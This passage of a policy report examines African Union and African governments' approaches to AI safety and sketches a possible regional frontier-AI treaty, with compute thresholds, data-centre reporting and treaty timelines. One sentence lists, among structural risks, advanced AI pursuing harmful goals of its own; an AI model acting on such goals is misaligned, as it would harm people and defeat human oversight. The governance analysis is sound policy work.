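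*Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*, by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council, treats the AU's advisory group on AI as the expert group that the strategy promised. The Commission published the group's terms of reference in February 2025. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has representatives from Africa's regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks, who serve for four years. It advises on elections, cybersecurity, disinformation, early warning of conflict and the ethics of military AI. Frontier models could affect all of these, but the group's listed tasks don't include testing or restraining the models.

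At the Council's second session on AI, in March 2025, the Commission's chairperson warned that AI could amplify existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and "even autonomous weapons", according to the African Union (2025). Foreign ministers or their representatives met for a third session on 16 April 2026. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) shows how much remained to be done:

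- The Commission should "expedite" a study and a common African position on AI, peace, security, democracy and development.
- It should also speed up the creation of an African fund for AI.
- It should "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI.
- Member states should carry out the 2024 strategy faster.

The Council can give binding orders, but here it mostly requested and encouraged. There is no sign that it has since adopted the common position.

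The AU has shown that it can finish a text of this kind. On 29 January 2024, its Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024), which addresses sovereignty, non-intervention and the peaceful settlement of disputes in cyberspace. Its drafters had decades of settled law to apply. There is much less law about AI, and the AI position also has to cover more. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing written before the April session, noted that the Council wanted the position to address issues affecting women, who face online harassment and disinformation. This breadth may explain some of the delay, but it may also make the finished text vaguer.

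The April communiqué contains one idea that could affect foreign developers. The Council called for policies that support keeping data in Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code, so that African countries can catch up. But it didn't name a company or government that should disclose anything. The code that trains or runs a model also reveals little about what the model can do, so if the aim is safety, test results would be more useful. They would also be much easier to hand over.

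Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April session as the start of a shift. The Council was at first enthusiastic about what AI could do for peace and development, but by 2026 it was focusing more on dependence on foreign technology and control over data. This reading seems fair, though the new realism is mostly about who owns AI and includes little about what the most capable models might do. Dersso and Habu want the Council to look next at autonomous weapons, the energy and water that data centres use, job losses, and human rights.

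They also warn that different parts of the AU are producing separate AI policies. Several parties could now claim to speak for Africa. The strategy gives the lead to the Commission, while the African Group negotiates at the UN. In February 2026, the heads of state made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI and digital health.

### The Kigali declaration

The broadest African agreement on AI was made outside the AU's own institutions. Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025 at the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted.

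Counts of the signatories differ. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025) gives the most common figure, 49 of the AU's 55 members. But AI Expo Africa's copy of the text, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states, plus the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies that promotes digital technology. Those 54 signatories match the total in The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025), so 52 states is probably right. The three members not listed are Tanzania, the Sahrawi Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which was fighting rebels supported by the host.

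That conflict also affected attendance at the summit. Okolo, who went, noticed that many Western development agencies that fund AI in Africa had stayed away, and that few AU staff were there apart from the Commission's chairperson and one commissioner.

The signatories promised to train specialists, share data, build computing centres and favour African suppliers when governments buy AI. They also endorsed an African scientific panel on AI, which would study risks as well as opportunities. The preamble refers to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, and the principles call for safeguards to prevent harm. But none of the seven groups of commitments is about safety, and the declaration contains no request to frontier developers or their home governments.

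#### Sixty billion dollars

The declaration's best-known promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed by governments, companies and charities. It is unclear how much, if anything, the fund has raised. A year after Kigali, the Peace and Security Council was still asking the Commission to set up an African AI fund.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched another plan, the "AI 10 Billion Initiative", in Nairobi in February 2026. In October their officials met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a separate 10-billion-dollar fund as the core of a 50-billion-dollar effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). These figures are hard to add up because they are targets and proposals, and some might draw on the same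 donors.

Safety work also depends on funding, because a centre of excellence can't test models without staff and computers. The strategy's short section on raising funds gives no sum. If the fund reached 60 billion dollars, it could pay for many such centres, but the declaration earmarks it for infrastructure, companies, training and research, with no share set aside for safety.

### The Africa AI Council

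The Kigali signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, established it in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council has seven government ministers and eight independent members, chosen from more than 400 applicants (Tech and Biz). Its six themes are infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance.

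The independent members include Vukosi Marivate, a South African specialist in African-language AI. They also include Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa and Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, as The Herald's *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council* reports. These executives know the industry and could help bring investment. But if the council wanted to demand Google's safety tests, it would have to discuss this in front of one of Google's senior managers.

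The Africa AI Council first met in person in early March 2026, alongside a mobile phone industry fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) describes progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decisions. There is no sign yet of the working group on AI safety that Brookings suggested.

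### How often do African governments talk about safety?

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten African states and the AU from 2023 to 2026. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen states and the AU.

They distinguish two kinds of safety. Proximate safety covers harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased software, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural safety covers slower or larger dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies, weaker democratic control, and advanced AI that pursues harmful goals of its own.

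Iluobe and Selvan rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They sorted the public statements into those that mainly promote AI, those that stress rules and responsible use, and those that balance the two.

All fourteen strategies got the highest rating for development. Attention to safety varied much more.

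| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
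| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania | Low | Not studied |
| Uganda | Not studied | Low |

Officials in four of these states pay more attention to safety in written strategies than in speeches. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister is the AU's champion for AI. Iluobe and Selvan open with his statement, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

Governments that discussed safety mostly meant immediate harms. Nigeria's strategy has a formal method for assessing risks, and Kenya's covers job losses and the power of large platforms. Iluobe and Selvan found little about increasingly capable frontier systems in any of the documents. Segun and colleagues similarly found that few African states had done any work on AI safety by late 2023.

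The ratings are rough. The statements come only from occasions when AI was the main subject, and Iluobe and Selvan left some out because of language problems. They read and rated each document because they judged the corpus too small and varied for statistical methods. They don't report checking whether different readers would give the same ratings. South Africa's rating is also hard to interpret, because the government withdrew its draft policy in April 2026. A strategy shows what a government wants to be seen planning, which may be more than it can carry out.

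For frontier AI, the bigger problem is that the safety rating combines both kinds of risk with ethics and general governance. A strategy can score well by discussing deepfakes and privacy at length, which is probably how the AU got its medium-to-high score. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon also doesn't clearly fit either category of risk. Existing policies give structural risks very little attention. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the policies seem to give them "no attention at all", but Kenya raises concerns about platform power and the AU strategy has a clause on existential risk.

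### How the strategy compares with earlier positions

In 1995 and in the pathogen talks, African negotiators knew what they wanted and from whom. The table compares those positions with the AI strategy.

| | South Africa on nuclear weapons, 1995 | African Group on pathogens, 2026 | AU strategy on AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demand | Eight principles, including a ban on nuclear tests | 20 percent of vaccines, treatments and tests, under binding contracts | Fairer global governance, with more African participation |
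| Named addressee | Mainly the five nuclear-weapon states | Manufacturers and the governments of rich countries | No frontier developer or home government |
| Offered or withheld | Support for making the treaty permanent | Pathogen samples, and agreement to the annex | Nothing |
| Mandated negotiator | South Africa's delegation, on the deputy president's instructions | The African Group | The AU Commission, but without a position to negotiate |
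| Deadline | The conference of April and May 1995 | May 2027 | 2030 for the strategy's own aims, and none for anyone else |

The AI strategy is strongest on who would negotiate, because the Commission at least has a clear mandate to lead, and weakest on what Africa could offer or withhold. It recommends standards for governments' purchases of AI, which could have been a start, but it presents them as a way to make AI fair and inclusive within Africa and doesn't suggest using them to bargain with developers.

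This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AU. Nothing like the 1995 conference existed for AI in 2024, so the AU could hardly have built its demands around a deadline. The 1995 position also belonged to a single state, which could decide much faster than 55 governments might. A clear position doesn't guarantee results either, since the pandemic annex is still unfinished.

The Cairo declaration of 1964, which led to the Treaty of Pelindaba, is a closer match for the strategy because neither is binding. But African leaders in Cairo specified what they were ready to give up and what kind of agreement they wanted. The strategy's clause on existential risk gives future negotiators a subject and an office to handle it, but they would still have to work out what Africa wanted.

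The biosafety plan that Africa CDC began in 2021 was also a continental programme that governments were free to ignore. It fell far short of its target for certified laboratories, but evaluators could measure the shortfall because the target was numerical. The AI strategy's safety section has no numbers or dates, and the AU has put off choosing the indicators for its readiness index. The reviewers in 2027 may therefore find it hard to tell whether the safety work has failed.

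### Should development come first?

The AU's infrastructure department wrote the strategy to help member states use AI in farming, health and education, so its defenders can reply that it was never meant as arms control. Most national AI strategies elsewhere also put growth first, and Iluobe and Selvan agree that Africa isn't unusual in this.

The argument from poverty is stronger, because so many Africans have no electricity. A health minister choosing between powering a clinic and studying a danger that may never arrive should power the clinic. On this view, AI safety can wait until countries have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who goes further, saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while electricity is so scarce.

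Elumelu's argument counts against the strategy's plans for AI in farming and schools as much as against its work on safety. Okolo makes a more careful version of this argument. She thinks investment in power, internet access and education could help people even if enthusiasm for AI fades, but warns governments not to let AI distract them from those basic needs.

The economic benefits are uncertain too. The strategy concedes that evidence of AI's effect on African economies is lacking. Its estimate of a gain of 110 to 220 billion dollars a year assumes that Africa gets 5 percent of a consultancy's worldwide figure. It also says that AI could add 1.5 trillion dollars to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP", but elsewhere it puts that GDP at about 3.4 trillion dollars, which would make the gain 44 percent. Governments that act on estimates like these can't consistently dismiss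 severe risks for being speculative.

Iluobe and Selvan answer the luxury argument by pointing to harms that have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tension. They also think technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. Okolo gives an example from Kigali, where attendees at a session sponsored by Google and two other organisations received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa".

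Ugwumba makes a related criticism of the strategies themselves, arguing that "development" can't replace regulation and that relying on it lets companies help write the rules meant to govern them. Pursuing development does make it much harder to refuse a company that promises jobs or investment. But a government can pursue development and still set firm rules, as African governments did when they insisted on the right to refuse modified seed. The AI strategy's problem is that it pursues development with few rules for outsiders.

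The development argument also depends on safety work competing with development for the same money. A testing centre would do so because it needs computers and skilled staff, but diplomacy would do so much less. African governments already send people to the UN's meetings on AI, and asking for developers' test results there would take a paragraph in a speech and some preparation. The AU had also accepted that severe risks were part of its job when it told the Commission to lead on them.

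## Could a regional treaty on frontier AI work as the nuclear one did?

A regional AI treaty could copy several parts of the Treaty of Pelindaba, but that treaty's central idea, keeping nuclear weapons off African soil, wouldn't work for AI. A ban on training frontier models in Africa would leave Africans just as exposed to them, because companies train the models elsewhere and deliver them over the internet. A more useful treaty would set conditions for using these models in hospitals, banks and power grids, and require the few large African data centres to report what their biggest customers are doing. The harder problem is time, since even Africa's fastest recent treaty took about four years to negotiate and bring into force.

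### Treaties that researchers have proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. According to MIRI's summary (2026), members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. If other methods failed, states could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

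That plan depends on the two governments that African states have least influence over. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would start with other countries. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. Penalties would rise in agreed steps, up to complete economic isolation, as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population.

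Africa's governments would bring this coalition about 18 percent of the world's people but only about 3 percent of its GDP. Africa and the EU together would easily pass the population threshold and come close to the GDP threshold.

The penalties are a bigger obstacle. The plan expects members to share the cost of any retaliation, but the United States or China could pressure them one at a time. Zimbabwe lost all its American health aid in 2026 after rejecting a deal on much smaller matters. Few African finance ministers would risk a similar loss to join a trade embargo on the United States.

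Pelindaba worked differently. African states first accepted rules for their own territory, then asked outside powers for a few promises.

### An illustrative African treaty

The table sketches how that method might carry over to AI. It is only an illustration, and no government has put it forward.

| Part | What it might require | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or shown by tests to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks | California's threshold |
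| Training in Africa | A licence from the host government, which must see safety tests first | Pelindaba's ban, softened |
| Hosting | Data centres above 10 megawatts register, identify their large customers and report large training runs | Declarations to nuclear inspectors |
| Critical services | A hospital, bank or grid operator sees test results in its users' languages, and can keep working if the model fails | Consent to modified seed |
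| Incidents | Operators report serious failures within 72 hours, and a small commission warns every member | Outbreak reporting to WHO |
| Protocol for developer states | They share test results and warnings, and give notice before cutting off a critical service | Pelindaba's protocols |
| Undertaking for companies | The same duties, in a standard contract that public buyers require | The vaccine contracts now under negotiation |

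Companies can't join a treaty between states, so they would need a contract. They might accept much of it. California already makes developers publish similar safety documents, so sending them to an African commission would take almost no extra work. Providing test results for Hausa or Amharic would take a little more.

Developer states would be harder to persuade. The nuclear powers joined Pelindaba's protocols largely because they had to change so little. For the same reason, developer states might promise to share warnings, but they probably wouldn't promise to give notice before cutting off a model. At least the United States probably wouldn't, as it gave Anthropic's foreign customers no notice in June 2026. China has ratified Pelindaba's protocols, unlike the United States, and might see some advantage in joining an AI protocol before the United States did.

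### What would the definition cover?

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication, is an obvious starting point for a definition. Suppose a company in Africa had 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. Together they would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach the threshold.

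A company probably wouldn't train for that long. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. With 32,000 of the same chips, the run would take 90 days.

African sites can be compared with this example by their electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and runs on about 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, 10,000 chips would need about 16 megawatts. The times below assume the same ratio and that the whole site is used for a single run.

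| Site | Position in late 2026 | Size | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI cloud | Installation began in August | Just over 400 chips | About 20 years |
| Nexus, near Casablanca, first building | Early design | 20 megawatts | About 7½ months |
| Nexus, complete | Planned | 180 megawatts | About 25 days |
| Two Cape Town data centres | Approved in July | 174 megawatts together | About 26 days |
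| New Carlisle, United States | Operating | About 1,040 megawatts | About 4 days |

The first row comes from tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). The companies building that cluster call it Africa's most powerful AI cloud, which is hard to reconcile with the 3,000 chips that Cassava planned for South Africa. Cassava's other 12,000 chips are meant for four more countries, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*. That would make it much harder to use them all for a single large run.

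The Moroccan project is the most likely to matter. *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca* (Daoudi, 2026) reports that the first building is only in early design and that the whole platform should reach 180 megawatts. Six months earlier, the target was 36 megawatts of AI computing by the end of 2027 (Middle East AI News, *Nexus Core Systems signs Morocco AI factory MoU*, 2026). *Le Maroc, futur leader continental africain des data centers et de l'IA* (allAfrica, 2026) gives an eventual figure of 500 megawatts, more than the five leading African countries have installed today. The first building should use chips that are much newer than the H100 and do more work for the same electricity, so the times in the table are probably too long.

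The Cape Town figure (Whitehead, 2026, *Cape Town Approves Two Hyperscale Data Centres Totalling ~174MW*) is weaker evidence, because such data centres often run ordinary cloud services. *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026) reports that Vodacom, a South African phone company, is also planning a billion-dollar AI venture in Egypt and sees South Africa and Kenya as its other hubs.

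Plans like these are often delayed. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) links the 2026 suspension of a flagship Kenyan project to the gap between such ambitions and the power African grids can supply. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) forecasts that the continent's capacity in 2030 will be about equal to that of one large American AI campus.

A training run at an African site could therefore plausibly exceed 10²⁶ operations within a few years, but by then it would be far behind the frontier. The largest run Epoch AI lists already used five times as many operations, and the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

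A fixed threshold would also miss more capable models as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about 4 × 10²⁴, without having to report it. The treaty would need to put the threshold in an annex that its commission could change every year. It would also need the second test in the sketch, which is based on what a model can do and would also catch small biological models.

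### Which differences from nuclear weapons matter?

*From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) lists three common reasons for thinking that nuclear governance won't work for AI: governments don't control the technology, nobody can reliably verify what others are doing, and AI is harder to contain. Jones replies that these are reasons for nuclear experts to get involved. That is fair advice to them, but a treaty drafter still has to deal with each problem.

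The most serious problem is that models reach users from abroad. Nuclear danger crosses borders too, so the Treaty of Pelindaba has a protocol in which nuclear-armed states promise not to use nuclear weapons against its members. Such promises address the danger because only governments can launch nuclear missiles. But a criminal in any country could use a frontier model against a bank in Lusaka, and a promise from Washington or Beijing wouldn't stop them, so an AI-free zone wouldn't work. A treaty could still control which models African hospitals and banks rely on, much as the Cartagena Protocol lets governments control which genetically modified seeds they import.

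The ease of copying models creates a similar problem. South Africa's six bombs needed enriched uranium, which took a special plant years to produce, and the country could dismantle them under inspection. The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable hard disk. Once a developer has published them, no African government can get every copy back, so a ban on possessing a published model would be close to useless. The treaty could require African data centres to protect weights that are still secret from theft.

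Civilian uses of AI don't rule out a regional treaty, but they change what it must regulate. The Treaty of Pelindaba allows peaceful nuclear technology while banning nuclear explosive devices. The same AI model can help a nurse read a scan and help a hacker, so an AI treaty has to regulate how people use a covered model and leave most uses alone. A rule that made clinics give up useful software would be harmful, and governments would probably ignore it.

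It matters less that no African state has a frontier AI programme to renounce, since more than forty states joined the Treaty of Pelindaba without any nuclear weapons to give up. Only South Africa had built them, and giving them up gave it credibility in 1995 that members of an AI treaty could not gain in the same way.

#### Inspecting computers

Verification would be difficult, though not hopeless. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and take samples. They start from a government's declaration and look for material that is missing or shouldn't be there. Computing leaves much less evidence, since a chip that has just trained a dangerous model looks the same as one used for weather forecasts.

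Data centres are easier to find than training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates their size from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But a data centre can serve many customers at once, so its size doesn't show whether anyone is using it for one enormous training run. A company could also split a run between sites in different countries.

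MIRI's approach is to track AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. An African commission would have no authority over any of these companies, but it could visit the few large data centres in Africa, compare their power use with their customer records, and ask about any customer that used thousands of chips for weeks.

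Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and concluded that inspection powers were vital where they existed. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice and the host government can't refuse them. But the United States rejected one plan for biological inspections because it feared they would expose companies' secrets, and AI companies would raise the same objection about their code and customers.

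If something like MIRI's draft ever took effect, a country with a large, unexplained data centre could face sanctions or even an attack, so African governments would have their own reason to want inspectors. Inspections in South Africa after 1991 helped convince its neighbours that the bombs were gone, and a regional commission could offer similar reassurance about data centres.

### Banning what nobody does

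No company trains frontier models in Africa, so for the next year or two, African states would give up almost nothing by banning such training there, and the ban would achieve almost nothing. If the treaty contained only that ban, African diplomats would do better to spend their time on something else.

The objection is weaker over a longer period. Most of Pelindaba's members also banned something they weren't doing, and the ban later hindered Namibia when it wanted to sell uranium to India. Such rules start to matter when somebody makes an attractive offer. Morocco can agree fairly easily today that companies must report large training runs, but the same rule will be much harder to pass once a foreign company has spent a billion dollars near Casablanca and is threatening to leave.

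A common rule would also make it harder for a company to avoid requirements by choosing a different host country. If Kenya alone required reports, a developer could go to Egypt. A treaty would not have this advantage if the likely hosts stayed out, and they have the most to lose from joining. Ratification by Morocco, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa would therefore matter more than ratification by thirty countries without a large data centre.

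Even a very small commission to run the treaty would probably cost about as much as AFCONE, which members have struggled to fund. Investors might choose countries with fewer rules. A permanent ban could also stop an African university or company from one day training a powerful model of its own, which is a good reason to prefer licences.

Governments might also sign the treaty, announce that Africa is protected, and do nothing about the foreign models their banks already use. The rules on critical services and incidents therefore matter more than the rules on training, because they apply to things already happening.

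### How long would it take?

The Treaty of Pelindaba took effect 45 years after the Cairo declaration, but 27 of those years passed before drafting began, mainly because of apartheid South Africa. A better comparison counts from when governments or experts began working on a text.

| Agreement | Work on the text began | Signed or adopted | In force | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Pelindaba | 1991 | April 1996 | July 2009 | 28 |
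| Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data | 2011 | June 2014 | June 2023 | 15 |
| African Continental Free Trade Area | 2015 | March 2018 | May 2019 | 22 |

Of the three treaties, the Malabo Convention is the closest in subject to AI. It needed the fewest ratifications, fifteen, but took nine years after adoption to get them. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* reports that the convention took effect 30 days after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth, and asks whether it can work for the whole region without larger states such as Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia.

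The Malabo Convention required a lot from governments and gave them little in return. It covers cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024), so a government might need new laws in all three areas. A government could also pass those laws without joining. Some of the delay was administrative. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but didn't deposit its ratification papers until February 2022, according to an African Union list (2024).

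The free trade agreement entered into force about 14 months after it was signed. Members could expect easier access to one another's markets, and a country that stayed out risked losing trade to its neighbours. Several presidents also championed it personally. But governments moved quickly partly because they postponed difficult details, including many tariffs and the rules on which goods count as African. A pilot scheme for trading under the agreement began only in October 2022.

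An AI treaty would resemble Malabo more than the trade agreement unless it gave members something they couldn't easily get alone. Wasil and colleagues found that the nuclear and chemical agencies encourage states to take part by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. An African AI commission could offer its members shared test results, joint purchasing and time on a common computing cluster. Smaller countries would probably be more willing to join for those benefits than to prevent catastrophes.

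If governments started negotiating in early 2027, an AI treaty would enter into force in about 2031 at the pace of the free trade agreement, in 2039 at Malabo's pace, and in 2045 at Pelindaba's.

Frontier AI is moving much faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow fourfold in the 14 months that the trade agreement took to come into force. Expectations about AI have also changed quickly. In April 2025 Jones wrote that most machine learning experts thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2060. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build it, and the date could easily be wrong.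 But even if it came two years later than he expects, it would arrive at about the same time as a new treaty that moved as quickly as the fastest of the three.

African governments could shorten the wait for a treaty to take effect. A state can apply a treaty provisionally from the day it signs, before its parliament ratifies it, if its own law allows this. The treaty could also take effect with five or six members, as long as they included the countries with the large data centres. Exchanging incident reports doesn't require a treaty, so regulators in Kenya and South Africa could start next month.
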